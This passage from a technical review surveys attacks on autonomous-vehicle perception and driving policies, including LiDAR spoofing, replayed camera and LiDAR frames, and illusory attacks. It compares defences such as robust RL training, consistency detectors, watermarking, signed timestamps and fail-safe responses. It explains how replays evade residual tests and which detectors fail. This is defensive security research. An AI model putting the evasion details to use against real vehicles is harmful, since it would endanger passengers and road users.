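| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and an SA-PPO-style penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory gave almost no protection by itself, but it helped policies that also trained against an attacker. This makes sense because a series of readings can reveal how the attacker behaves, even when a single false reading is impossible to recognise. In the small grid where an attacker repeatedly steered an agent into a trap, a planning program found a policy with just eight memory states that almost cancelled the effect of the attack.

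The combined method also lost much less normal performance than SA-PPO. Its reward was 6% below the ordinary policy's on Ant and 13% below on HalfCheetah, while SA-PPO's was 25% and 49% below. However, it needs more computation, since each round collects one batch of simulated experience for the policy and another for the attacker.

In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) clean up the input before the policy receives it, which avoids the need to train an attacker. Their simplest method rounds each number. This hides a small error unless the error pushes the number across a boundary between two rounded values, much as coarse steering hid small errors for the racing driver in the previous tests. A second method, vector quantisation, replaces each reading with the closest entry in a learned list, and a third uses a network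 trained to remove noise. They report that these filters, especially vector quantisation, protected simulated robots against several attacks.

### Methods designed for driving

An attacker can simply try to reduce a walking robot's reward, but for a car, collisions are a better target, as in the earlier left-turn attacks. He, Huang and Lv (2024) describe a method called DARRL in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*. It trains a driving policy against an attacker that tries to cause safety violations such as collisions. The policy maximises its reward subject to limits on how much the attack may change its actions and its expected safety cost. Training enforces limits of this kind with weights that rise while the policy exceeds a limit. The researchers tested DARRL on a motorway, a slip road and a junction.

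DARRL's attacker looks for the best false observation at one moment and doesn't plan a sequence of them. A successor, IGCARL, instead trains its attacker with SAC and rewards it only for collisions. The IGCARL paper, *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), sets two limits on the driving policy. Its actions must have a low collision risk when observations are true, as estimated by the attacker's critic network, and when observations are false they must stay close to what it would have done with true ones. A false reading might then change its braking from 5 to 6 metres per second squared, but shouldn't turn braking into acceleration.

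CARRL, introduced in January 2026 in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), trains a driving policy against an attacker that may act in only five of 30 steps. This is closer to how a budget-limited attacker behaves, but it gives the policy few attacked steps to learn from. CARRL therefore stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws equally from both for each training batch. It limits changes in the policy's actions only at the attacked steps.

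Both studies used an unprotected left turn in the SUMO traffic simulator. In the table, success means completing the turn without a collision, and the attacker could shift each input by up to 0.05.

| Attack | Policy | Success, no attack | Average speed, no attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | PPO | 100% | 13.05 m/s | 1.0% |
| Every step | DARRL | 98.5% | 12.78 m/s | 68.2% |
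| Every step | IGCARL | 100% | 12.57 m/s | 87.2% |
| Up to five steps | PPO | 100% | 12.97 m/s | 12.7% |
| Up to five steps | DARRL | 81.7% | 12.73 m/s | 42.2% |
| Up to five steps | CARRL | 100% | 10.98 m/s | 95.6% |

IGCARL gained a great deal of protection while driving 4% slower than PPO. CARRL drove 15% slower than PPO, which Wei and colleagues describe as a trade-off for more cautious driving. This caution may explain part of CARRL's success, because a slower car has more room for mistakes whatever it has learned about attacks. With firm braking, a car needs 16.8 metres to stop from 12.97 metres per second but only 12.1 metres from 10.98. An ordinary policy trained to drive at CARRL's speed would make a fairer comparison.

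Other results suggest that the exact margins are unreliable. When it wasn't under attack, DARRL completed 98.5% of its turns in one study and 81.7% in the other, although the same research group ran both on much the same task. IGCARL also did better when the attacker could shift each input by 0.05 (87.2%) than by 0.03 (74.5%). The larger limit permits every attack that the smaller one does, so the strongest attack under it must be at least as effective. The learned attacker must have failed to find stronger attacks at 0.05, so 87.2% is too optimistic as a worst case.

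When Wei and colleagues dropped the five-attack limit and let the attacker act at every step, CARRL still matched the success rate of the best existing methods, with 26.83% fewer collisions. But its success rate fell from 95.6% to 61.3% when the limit on the size of the attacker's changes rose from 0.05 to 0.07.

These policies, like those in the earlier left-turn attacks, received numbers describing the traffic, not images or point clouds. The training also takes a lot of computation. In IGCARL, calculating one false observation takes 50 small steps, so 3,000 training drives of up to 30 decisions each could require 4.5 million steps. Each step would take much more computation for a policy with a camera and a LiDAR.

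### Removing a sensor during training

Sensor dropout discourages a fusion policy from relying on one sensor. During training, the software blanks one modality at random moments, so the policy has to drive with the remaining inputs. This requires no attacker and almost no extra computation.

Training with dropout has a mixed effect on spoofing. The toy fusion network from earlier, with weights of 0.2 for the camera and 0.8 for the LiDAR, misses a real truck whenever the LiDAR is blank. Dropout would have to bring both weights above the network's threshold of 0.5, for example to 0.6 each. The network could then recognise a truck from either sensor alone, which protects it against a removal attack, but it would also accept a ghost that appears in only one sensor.

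Designers can reduce this side effect by giving the network a flag that marks a blank sensor. The network can then rely on one sensor when the other is blank and require agreement when both are working. But a spoofed sensor doesn't trigger the flag, so removal attacks would become easier again.

Dropout also prepares a policy for missing data, whereas a replayed image gives it clear but false data. Another reason for caution is that in the maze experiments described earlier, some robots trained with sensor failures learned to keep driving blind.

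### Weighing sensors by confidence or age

Fusion software can give less weight to a sensor that seems unreliable. A standard rule for combining two distance estimates uses weights of 1/σ², where σ is each sensor's typical error:

distance = (camera weight × camera distance + LiDAR weight × LiDAR distance) / (sum of the weights)

Suppose the camera correctly places a truck at 45 metres, with a typical error of 3 metres. A LiDAR scan from one second earlier places it at 60 metres. A current scan would have a typical error of 0.3 metres, so if the software treats the old scan as current, it gives the LiDAR 100 times the camera's weight and estimates the distance at 59.9 metres, almost 15 metres too far.

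Weighting by age improves the result considerably. If the software knows that the scan is a second old, it might raise the typical error it assumes for the LiDAR to 5 metres, which changes the result to 49 metres. Better still, it can subtract the distance the car has travelled since the scan. A policy can make a similar correction if its inputs include the age of each observation and the commands it has given since.

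With a false timestamp, though, the software goes back to 59.9 metres. Confidence estimated from the data itself doesn't solve the problem either, because an old scan is as clear as a new one. Confidence weighting works better against glare, fog and noise, which visibly degrade the data.

### What a certificate covers

Tests can show only that a defence survived the attacks its designers tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee for every input in a stated set, so its value depends on what the set contains.

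COMMIT (Huang, Chu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) certifies how well detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data withstand "semantic" changes, such as turning or shifting an object within a stated range. The method runs the detector on many copies of the input with random noise added and calculates how much the combined output can change. The guarantee covers whether the detector finds the object and how well its box overlaps the true one, and it holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

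This helps when a car meets a truck parked at an unusual angle. The certificate covers only the detector's output, so it doesn't guarantee that the car will brake. It also doesn't cover arbitrary false LiDAR points, or an old scan paired with a current image. Xiong and Chang group COMMIT with methods that address changes in space or in the traffic scene but not mismatches in time.

### Why replayed frames are so hard to train against

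Robust training, like certification, protects a policy only against changes in the permitted set. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its full range, a single brightness level. A replayed frame changes pixels by far more. If a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a truck 2.5 metres wide appears 56 pixels wide at 45 metres and 42 pixels wide at 60. If the truck is 45 metres away now and was 60 metres away a second ago, replacing the current image with the earlier one turns a strip about seven pixels wide on each side of the truck into road or sky. The brightness there may change by a hundred levels, although the image looks completely normal.

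The driving methods have a similar problem. Suppose their software divides distances by 200 metres, the range within which the car observes other vehicles. A limit of 0.05 then allows a distance error of up to 10 metres. If the car is travelling at 54 km/h, replaying a reading from one second ago misplaces a stopped truck by 15 metres and an oncoming car at the same speed by 30 metres. These errors are 0.075 and 0.15 on the same scale, and CARRL had already lost much of its protection at 0.07.

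Input filters are unlikely to help when the false input is an old frame. A filter that moves unusual readings towards familiar ones should leave the frame almost unchanged, because it is already a familiar, genuine reading.

Designers could add old frames to the permitted set, but SA-PPO's penalty would then discourage necessary reactions. If training limited the change in the brake command to 0.1 between any two images of the truck taken 15 metres apart, the policy would need at least 150 metres to go from no braking to full braking. With a limit of zero, it would have to brake equally hard at every distance.

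Training against an attacker that replays frames avoids this, because it rewards safe results instead of unchanged actions. The policy could learn to brake early in case the image is old. This also has a drawback, which we can estimate from the truck scene. If a bend hides the truck until it is 30 metres away, a car with current images can stop in time from 54 km/h. If its images may be up to one second old, it has to slow to about 41 km/h before the bend on every drive, even when no one is attacking.

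None of the training methods above used replayed frames, so nobody knows how close a trained policy could come to this figure, or whether it could beat it. The only apparent test of a robust driving policy against replay is inconclusive. Xiong and Chang attacked their own version of DARRL, but they say they trained every policy they attacked on clean observations. Their version was therefore probably never trained against the attacker that DARRL's defence depends on, and its collision rates are weak evidence about the original method.

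Memory might help a driving policy detect old images. If the truck was 46 metres away a moment ago, an image that places it at 60 metres can't be current. STA's repeated switching between old and new images would produce many such jumps. A constant delay produces a jump only when it starts. After that, the policy would have to detect that the scene responds late to its steering and braking.

### A policy that estimates whether it is under attack

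A car loses less time if it becomes cautious only when it has reason to suspect an attack. Moradi, Alidoost Nia and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework for Security Enhancement in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a PPO agent that works this way in the CARLA simulator. The agent faces denial-of-service attacks, which flood or block a car's network so that sensor data arrives late or not at all. The car has a front camera and a LiDAR, but the inputs listed for the policy include the camera image and not the LiDAR point cloud.

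The agent estimates the probability that it is under attack, starting at 20%. At each step it receives either a warning or an all-clear, which is right 90% of the time, and updates the estimate with Bayes' rule. Each warning multiplies the odds of an attack by nine, and each all-clear divides them by nine. One warning raises the probability from 20% to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%. If an all-clear follows the first warning, the probability returns to 20%.

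The policy sets steering and throttle, and also chooses whether to do nothing, halve the throttle or use the last valid sensor data. The software carries out either countermeasure only if the estimated probability of an attack is above 50%. The reward combines a score for good driving with a smaller one for security. Under attack, a countermeasure earns 1 security point and doing nothing loses 1. Without an attack, a countermeasure loses half a point and doing nothing earns 0.1. By these figures alone, a countermeasure scores better on average than doing nothing once the probability of an attack exceeds 23%, so the 50% rule blocks some countermeasures that the reward favors.

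Reusing the last valid data also makes the car drive on old information, much like a delay attack. At the agent's top target speed of 22 km/h, data one second old misplaces a stationary object by about six metres. That may be acceptable during a short interruption but becomes dangerous in a long one. Halving the throttle seems safer, although it doesn't apply the brakes.

The evidence for the agent is limited. Moradi and colleagues conclude that it reduced collisions by 38% and kept 92% of its planned functions during attacks. But their results section contains only training curves. It includes no collision rates and no side-by-side results for the simpler drivers that the agent reportedly outperformed. The curves show that the distance covered per drive rose from 11 to almost 90 metres over 1,200 episodes, while the average distance from the lane centre doubled from about 0.2 to 0.4 metres.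 The team also reports testing spoofing in the introduction but lists it as future work in the conclusion.

The warning signal was simulated too. The software generated it from the true attack status and made it correct nine times out of ten. On a real car, the signal would come from a separate alarm system, such as one that monitors message timing, and its errors might not be independent from step to step. If an attacker replays old frames on schedule with current timestamps, a timing monitor could signal that there is no attack. One such signal would lower the agent's estimated probability of an attack from 20% to under 3%, and the agent would drive on at full speed.

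## How can a vehicle detect spoofed or replayed sensor data?

The cautious driving agent described above relied on a simulated warning signal, but a real car has to work out from its own data whether something is wrong. It can check a sensor's readings against the physics of light, earlier frames, another sensor or the car's own movements. The detection rate is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal frames or objects that do.

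### Counting false alarms

A sensor running at ten frames per second delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Attacks are also rare. If a car were attacked once in 10,000 hours of driving, it would have 360,000 false alarms for each real attack, and stopping at every alarm would do far more harm than good.

One way to reduce false reactions is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms hit frames independently, two in a row happen about once in 28 hours of continuous driving, and three in a row about once in three years. Waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 54 km/h travels three metres. Waiting also misses more attacks, because a detector that catches 95% of attacked frames catches three in a row only 86% of the time.

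In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because a bush that looks like a ghost object in one frame usually looks like one in the next. If a tenth of the false alarms came in runs of three, the stricter rule would leave about one false alarm an hour.

### Checking whether an object blocks light

A solid car stops laser pulses, so a LiDAR should record almost nothing behind it. CARLO, a detector from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tests this by drawing a cone from the sensor through each detected box and calculating

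g = points behind the box / all points in the cone

Suppose the cone contains 240 points. A real car might stop 230 of the pulses and let 10 through its windows, so g is 0.04. If the car is fake and consists of 60 false points, the other 180 pulses reach the road and buildings beyond, and g is 0.75.

This check takes about 5 milliseconds per box, but points on the ground make real and fake cars harder to tell apart. A second check divides the box into 25-centimetre cells and measures the share that LiDAR pulses passed through unobstructed. It separates real cars from fake ones cleanly but takes about 100 milliseconds. CARLO runs the fast check on every box and the slow one only on unclear cases, which takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

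On KITTI scenes, CARLO caught about 95% of the fake cars, and at least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were fake. If each test scene contained one fake car, that would still mean up to five false alarms per 1,000 frames, or roughly 170 an hour. The wrongly flagged objects were all real vehicles at least 40 metres away. A car at 54 km/h can stop in 30 metres, so it would have time to correct the mistake, but a car at motorway speed would not.

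CARLO did much worse in a later test. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, ran it on nuScenes recordings, where it flagged 48% of the frames with a fake car and 47% of the normal ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. The researchers attribute this to detectors whose boxes don't fit the objects tightly. Their LiDAR data and attacks also differed from those in the original tests, so CARLO's thresholds may not have suited them.

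Cho and colleagues mention a related detector, Shadow-Catcher, which examines the empty "shadow" that a solid object leaves behind it in the point cloud. Checks like these look for objects that shouldn't be there. A removal attack instead leaves a suspicious gap in the echoes from the road surface, which even an empty lane should return.

### Checking whether an object has a past

Real objects rarely appear suddenly, so one that does may be spoofed. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced 3D-TC2, which predicts where each object should be in the next frame and compares the prediction with the detector's bounding boxes.

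ADoPT, a detector by Cho and colleagues, checks whether individual LiDAR points are consistent over time. It estimates how the points in the last ten frames have moved, shifts them to where they should be now and overlays them on the new frame. It then groups nearby points into clusters. If a cluster contains only new points, ADoPT treats it as a possible fake because nothing in the earlier frames matches it.

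The table gives their results for dense attacks, which add up to 200 points in the shape of a road user.

| Detector | False alarms | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2, with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

ADoPT's advantage is largest for pedestrians, whose bounding boxes are small and hard to place. But false alarms in 4.5% of frames amount to about 1,600 an hour. ADoPT caught 85.4% of sparser fakes, which had up to 64 points, with false alarms in 9.3% of frames. The team also chose different clustering thresholds for the two kinds of attack, which a car on the road couldn't do without knowing which kind it faced.

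Speed is another problem. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds, and a car at 54 km/h travels more than 30 metres in that time. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

The tests cover ghosts that appear in a single frame. If a spoofer holds a ghost steady, it soon has a history in earlier frames, and both teams left such attacks to future work. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points as soon as the detector finds them, which would keep them out of that history. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also has no history in earlier frames, so automatic deletion could remove a real person the car needs to avoid.

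### Checking whether an object moves like its label

In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues developed PercepGuard to catch attacks that change an object's label. For example, a screen on the back of a van might make the software classify the van as a pedestrian. PercepGuard uses a network with memory to guess the object's class from only the positions and sizes of its bounding box over successive frames. It raises an alarm if the guess differs from the label.

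On recorded street scenes, PercepGuard caught up to 99% of attacks with at most 5% false alarms. Detection fell to 85.6% when the attacker knew about PercepGuard and also distorted the bounding box to look like a pedestrian's. Adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object brought detection back to 99% in simulation. A supposed pedestrian who keeps pace with a car at 54 km/h is implausible, whatever the shape of the box. In physical tests with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

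Other researchers got weaker results with PercepGuard. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), it had an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 sequences in which cars were labeled as pedestrians. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts bounding boxes only slightly to corrupt a vehicle's predicted path. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. This low rate is expected because the vehicle kept its correct label.

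*VOGUES* checks an object's parts as well as its outline, and tests whether those parts behave consistently over time. It reports an average detection rate of 96.78% with 3.29% false alarms. To evade it, attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object trackers.

### Comparing sensors with each other

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the camera to check the other sensors. It finds distinctive corners in the image, calculates their 3D positions from several frames and predicts where they should appear next, given the car's estimated movement. If false satellite signals place the car two metres to the left, the predicted corners no longer line up with those in the image. PhyScout also checks whether the corners inside an object's box change when the software reports that the object has vanished.

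PhyScout reportedly detected every kind of sensor spoofing in its tests within 100 milliseconds, using an ordinary processor. It depends on the camera, so it needs reasonable visibility. It also doesn't cover attacks through the car's network, where most replay attacks take place.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that PercepGuard and PhyScout would miss many replays, because an old LiDAR scan shows real cars moving normally and a small change to a timestamp causes no obvious conflict between sensors. Their detector learns to convert camera images and LiDAR scans into numbers that are similar when the image and scan come from the same moment. It compares each of the last three images with each of the last three scans, which gives nine similarity scores, and learns from normal driving which patterns of scores to expect.

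The detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attacked sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. With a constant delay, the AUC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. With randomly varying delays, it fell to 0.92 and 0.88, because some of the mismatches looked like ordinary timing variation. AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at any particular setting, so these figures don't show how often the detector would interrupt a normal drive.

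For end-to-end driving networks, *AD²* (2026) compares overlapping views from three cameras at two successive moments. An altered image may not match the view from a neighbouring camera or the previous frame. If an attacker replayed footage from all three cameras together, the images would still match across cameras and over time, except when the replay starts.

### The residual test

Many of these comparisons use the same calculation. The detector predicts a reading and subtracts the prediction from what the sensor reports, which leaves the residual r. Sensors are never exact, so r varies even without an attack. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its probability density is proportional to

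exp(−r² / 2σ²)

Taking the negative logarithm gives r²/2σ² plus a constant. The less likely a residual is, the larger this number becomes, so the detector calculates

q = r² / σ²

and raises an alarm when q exceeds a threshold. For several readings at once, r is a list of residuals and the formula becomes q = rᵀS⁻¹r, where the matrix S records how large the errors usually are and how they vary together. Xu, Deng and colleagues derive PhyScout's measure of error in the same way.

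For a single reading, q exceeds 10.8 in 0.1% of normal frames. Suppose the prediction places a stopped truck 45 metres away, and σ is half a metre. A replayed scan from one second ago puts the truck at 60 metres, so r is 15 metres and q is 900, which the detector easily catches. If a spoofer moves the truck by only one metre, q is about 4 and the detector does not flag the change.

The threshold of 10.8 lets through errors of up to 1.6 metres and gives 36 false alarms an hour. Raising it to 23.9 would reduce false alarms to one in 28 hours, but would let through errors of up to 2.4 metres. Keeping it at 10.8 and waiting for a second alarm would reduce false alarms by the same amount if they are independent, but would delay detection by a tenth of a second.

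Adding up q over several frames helps detect small, lasting errors. Over ten normal frames, the total averages 10 and exceeds 29.6 only 0.1% of the time. A constant error of one metre raises the average total to 50, so the detector usually catches it within a second. This works only while the prediction stays correct. If the false readings gradually shift the prediction towards them, as in the tracker attack described earlier, the residuals stay small.

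### How a replay passes the test

*Resilience Analysis of Deep Q-Learning Algorithms in Driving Simulations Against Cyberattacks*, by Aikins, Jagtap and Gao, notes that replays are hard to detect because the false data have the same signature as real data. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli (2009), shows this exactly, and a simple lane-keeping car illustrates the argument.

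Ten times a second, the car predicts its distance p from the lane centre and receives a reading y. It takes the average of the two as its estimate and steers back towards the centre, expecting 60% of the distance to remain in the next frame. Its next prediction is therefore

next p = 0.6 × (0.5p + 0.5y)

Now an attacker replays readings from a minute ago, when the car was on a similar stretch of road. The predictions now and a minute ago follow the same formula with the same readings. If they differ by d, the difference in the next frame is

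next d = 0.6 × 0.5 × d = 0.3d

A difference of five centimetres shrinks to about one millimetre in three frames. After that, the residuals nearly match the normal residuals from a minute earlier, so the test does not detect the attack, even though the real car may be drifting out of its lane.

The attacker needs a recording that matches the car's current road and position. Readings from a bend would produce large residuals on a straight road, and a replay that starts when the car is far from its recorded position would cause a visible jump. A car driving in the middle of a straight lane is the easiest target.

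### Adding a random signal to the steering

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, now called watermarking, adds a small random signal to the controls. The car knows each random nudge and includes it in its prediction. Current readings contain the effect of the latest nudges, but replayed readings contain the effect of nudges from a minute ago. The difference between the two predictions no longer dies away:

next d = 0.3d + current nudge − old nudge

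If a typical nudge moves the car sideways by s, the average q under replay rises from 1 to about 1 + 2.2s²/σ². The table applies this to the example car when σ is 4 centimetres and the detector adds up two seconds of data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test.

| Typical nudge per frame | Average q under replay | Chance of detection in two seconds | Added movement in the lane (standard deviation) |
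|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0 cm |
| 2 cm | 1.5 | About 10% | 2.5 cm |
| 4 cm | 3.2 | About 80% | 5 cm |
| 8 cm | 9.8 | Over 99% | 10 cm |

Smaller nudges take longer to reveal a replay. With 2-centimetre nudges, the detector needs about 20 seconds of data to catch nine replays in ten, and a car can leave its lane much sooner than that. Larger nudges work faster but make the car weave constantly, even when there is no attack. In Mo and Sinopoli's analysis, the loss in control performance grows in proportion to the variance of the added signal.

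The sensors also have to be precise enough to measure the nudges. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 4-centimetre movement shifts the image of an object 20 metres away by only two pixels. The method fails if the attacker can read the steering commands, because the attacker can then add the expected effect of each nudge to the old data.

A LiDAR can make the random change itself without disturbing the passengers, by skipping pulses as Petit and colleagues proposed. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) tests this idea, called PyCRA, on magnetic sensors that measure how fast a wheel turns. An attacker who notices the pause can stop transmitting, so the detector has to catch the false signal before the attacker reacts. If the attacker needs 200 microseconds to react and the sensor takes 10,000 samples a second,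 the detector gets only about two samples. A camera can't use this method because it doesn't emit a signal that it could pause.

### Signed timestamps and counters

Cryptography deals with replays more directly. The sensor attaches a timestamp, a message number and a code calculated from the whole message with a secret key. The receiver recalculates the code with its own key, and a mismatch shows that someone has altered the message.

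Suppose a LiDAR has just sent message 4,105. If an attacker sends an exact copy of message 4,095, the receiver rejects it because it has already received that number. If the attacker relabels the old scan as 4,106, the authentication code no longer matches. If the attacker blocks the real message 4,106 and delivers it a second later, the number and code are both correct, so the receiver has to compare the timestamp with its own clock to detect the delay. A receiver that tolerates a delay of 0.1 seconds still allows a position error of 1.5 metres at 54 km/h.

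Authenticating each scan with a keyed code would have blocked the replay attack on Autoware by Shahriar and colleagues, because their program could not have produced a valid code without the key. The program learned the LiDARs' ten-per-second timing and sent each forged scan just before the genuine one was due. A simpler monitor might also have noticed that scans were arriving at twice the usual rate.

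Signed messages can still carry false data. An attacker who controls the sensor's computer can sign false timestamps with the real key. Clocks are also vulnerable, because the standard protocol for synchronising them over automotive Ethernet has no built-in authentication. Shahriar and colleagues recommend combining several time sources, such as satellite time and local hardware clocks, but acknowledge that this adds overhead. Signatures also don't protect against a roadside laser, because the LiDAR receives the false echo and signs it like any other.

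### Monitoring the policy itself

A detector can also check the activations of a neural network driving policy, which are the numbers each layer computes from its input. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues recorded a PPO policy's activations during normal driving and then looked for unusual ones. This takes little extra computation because the policy already calculates the activations.

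The driving policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chose between changing lanes, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on. Three white-box attacks altered these inputs to make it brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes. The team trained eleven standard anomaly detectors on 500 normal samples and no attacked ones. Against the strongest version of each attack, eight detectors had an AUC of 1.00, and the weakest detector scored about 0.90.

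Pintor and colleagues then added a fail-safe action, in which the car pulls into an emergency lane and the drive ends. This prevented most of the crashes, but they had set the false-alarm rate to 10%. If that rate applied independently at each step, 98.5% of normal 40-step drives would also end in a false alarm, and the car would seldom crash simply because it nearly always pulled over. The high AUC suggests that a lower false-alarm rate could also work, but they didn't try one in the crash test.

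The detector also examines one step at a time and has no memory, so a replayed observation should look normal to it.

### Attackers who know the detector

The strongest test of a detector is an attack designed to evade it. CARLO did well in such a test. Its designers tried to shrink the fake car's bounding box so that it would contain less empty space, but moving and rotating the false points barely changed its size. The test is weaker evidence of how CARLO would perform against a spoofer who can place each point separately.

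PercepGuard did badly against *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack that uses a patterned umbrella to draw camera-based target-following systems closer to their target. One version of the pattern also keeps the target's bounding box moving plausibly. PercepGuard flagged only 2.8% of attacks using this version, below the 5% false-alarm rate in its original tests, so an alarm was not evidence of an attack.

There is a mathematical limit behind this. Let D be the total variation distance between everything the car might observe in a normal drive and everything it might observe under attack. For any detector,

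detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ D

If D is 0.02, no detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate can catch more than 2.1% of attacks. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) develops attacks designed to make D as small as possible. They keep the whole sequence of observations statistically consistent, and the strictest kind is undetectable even if the attacker changes the observations a lot.

In the attack on the three-state loop from the SA-MDP paper, for example, the agent is stuck in S1 but sees S2 at every step. It expects to see S2 after choosing to stay, so only the missing reward could reveal the attack.

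An illusory attack on a car would be much harder. The false scenery would have to respond correctly to each steering and braking command, which a plain recording can't do. The attacker would also have to control every measurement the detector uses. If the wheel and motion sensors still give true readings, the attacker has to keep the false images consistent with them, which restricts what those images can show.

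### What the car can do after an alarm

The simplest response is to ignore the suspect sensor. Aikins and colleagues ran a rare test of this on an RL policy that uses both LiDAR and a camera. They trained a deep Q-learning driver in CARLA, using camera images with each pixel already labelled as road, vehicle and so on, and then cut off or replayed each input.

| Change to the input | Driver's behaviour |
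|---|---|
| No LiDAR data | Almost the same as normal |
| No camera images | Crawled |
| No data at all | Mostly stopped |
| Old LiDAR data | Stop-and-go driving; most collisions at the side |
| Old camera images | Stop-and-go driving that followed the old images; most collisions head-on |

This driver was safer with no camera images than with old ones, so switching off a replayed camera would have helped. The stop-and-go driving also suggests that conflicting inputs can make an RL policy unstable, but the team described this behaviour without measuring it, and reported rewards instead of collision rates. The driver made little use of its LiDAR, and a policy that relied more on LiDAR might cope less well without it.

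The car can drop a sensor only if it can identify which one is giving false data. Otherwise, it can slow down to gain time, as described earlier for conflicts between sensors. Shahriar and colleagues suggest both slowing down and leaving a larger gap to other vehicles.

A more ambitious option is to train a separate policy for emergencies. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) does this with reinforcement learning for drones and small ground vehicles. The reward depends on how well the vehicle follows its rules, such as staying inside a boundary and away from obstacles. During training, the software estimates the vehicle's true state from its history, which limits how far false readings can mislead the policy.

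SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92% of attacks and prevented rule violations in 87.5%. It worked better as a backup that takes over after an alarm than as the main controller. The backup version trained four times as fast and brought vehicles to safety three times as fast, but it can't help if the detector misses the attack. On real vehicles, SpecGuard added up to about 15% to the computing load. The tests covered attacks on one sensor at a time, such as false satellite signals, and excluded LiDAR spoofing and projected camera images, so they provide only indirect evidence for cars.

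*D-SLAMSpoof* tests an attack on localisation and a response to it. The attack shows the LiDAR a false wall that moves towards the vehicle and away again, in steps small enough to pass the software's filter for bad matches. In simulation, it produced position errors of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a wall that stayed still. It succeeded in nearly all trials with real sensor data recorded indoors.

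The defence, ISD-SLAM, estimates the vehicle's movement a second time from motion sensors and wheel rotation, which a laser can't affect. It calculates

difference = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error

and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. In simulation it caught 97% of the attacked data, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The software then discards the LiDAR position and navigates by the motion sensors until the attack ends. After that it restarts LiDAR localisation and joins the new path to the old one.

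This can't go on for long, because small errors add up. If the car's estimated heading is wrong by half a degree, it drifts 13 centimetres sideways each second at 54 km/h. *D-SLAMSpoof* cites an error of 29 centimetres as enough to leave the lane on an ordinary road, and the car would reach that in just over two seconds. The paper also reports that the weights w₁ and w₂ were difficult to choose for an unfamiliar route. LiDARs that randomise their firing times should prevent the attack.

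Stopping isn't always safe, even though it is the most cautious response. Dash and colleagues point out that an attacker may capture a drone that lands whenever it detects an attack. A car that stops for every alarm can strand its passengers in a tunnel or a motorway lane. A better detector makes this easier for an attacker who only wants to stop the car, because a crude ghost that the fusion software would have ignored can still set off the alarm.

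## How are attacks and defences tested in simulation, and what do the results show about real cars?

Recorded data can't show how a false reading or an alarm would change a drive, because the recorded car doesn't react to either. A detector that stops the car for every crudely faked object can therefore score well on recordings, even though it would strand passengers on the road. dos Santos and Schoop, in *Towards a Simulation-based Framework for the Security Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe road tests of sensor attacks as costly and dangerous, and most researchers use a simulator instead.

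### The main test beds

Recorded datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes contain real sensor data, but they only allow open-loop tests, in which the car's actions don't change what its sensors record next. If false data hides a stopped truck, the next frame still comes from the original drive. The test can measure how often the detector misses the truck, but not whether the car would have hit it.

The simulator CARLA allows closed-loop tests. When the agent brakes, the simulated car slows down, and the next image shows the scene from the car's new position. The entrants in CARLA's public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard, all use the same interface for sensors and controls, so researchers can attack driving agents that other people built without changing the agents' code.

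Researchers can test a complete modular driving system by running Autoware with AWSIM, the Autoware project's simulator. AWSIM exchanges data with the driving software through ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware. Testers can replace messages in transit, as Shahriar and colleagues did with old LiDAR scans in the runs that ended in a head-on collision. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) consider platforms like this more realistic than CARLA but much harder to use. Researchers usually have to build their own system and scenarios, which makes their results difficult to reproduce.

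In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real parts, such as the driving computer or a sensor, to a simulated road. Real parts matter most for attacks that depend on timing, because processing time varies between computers.

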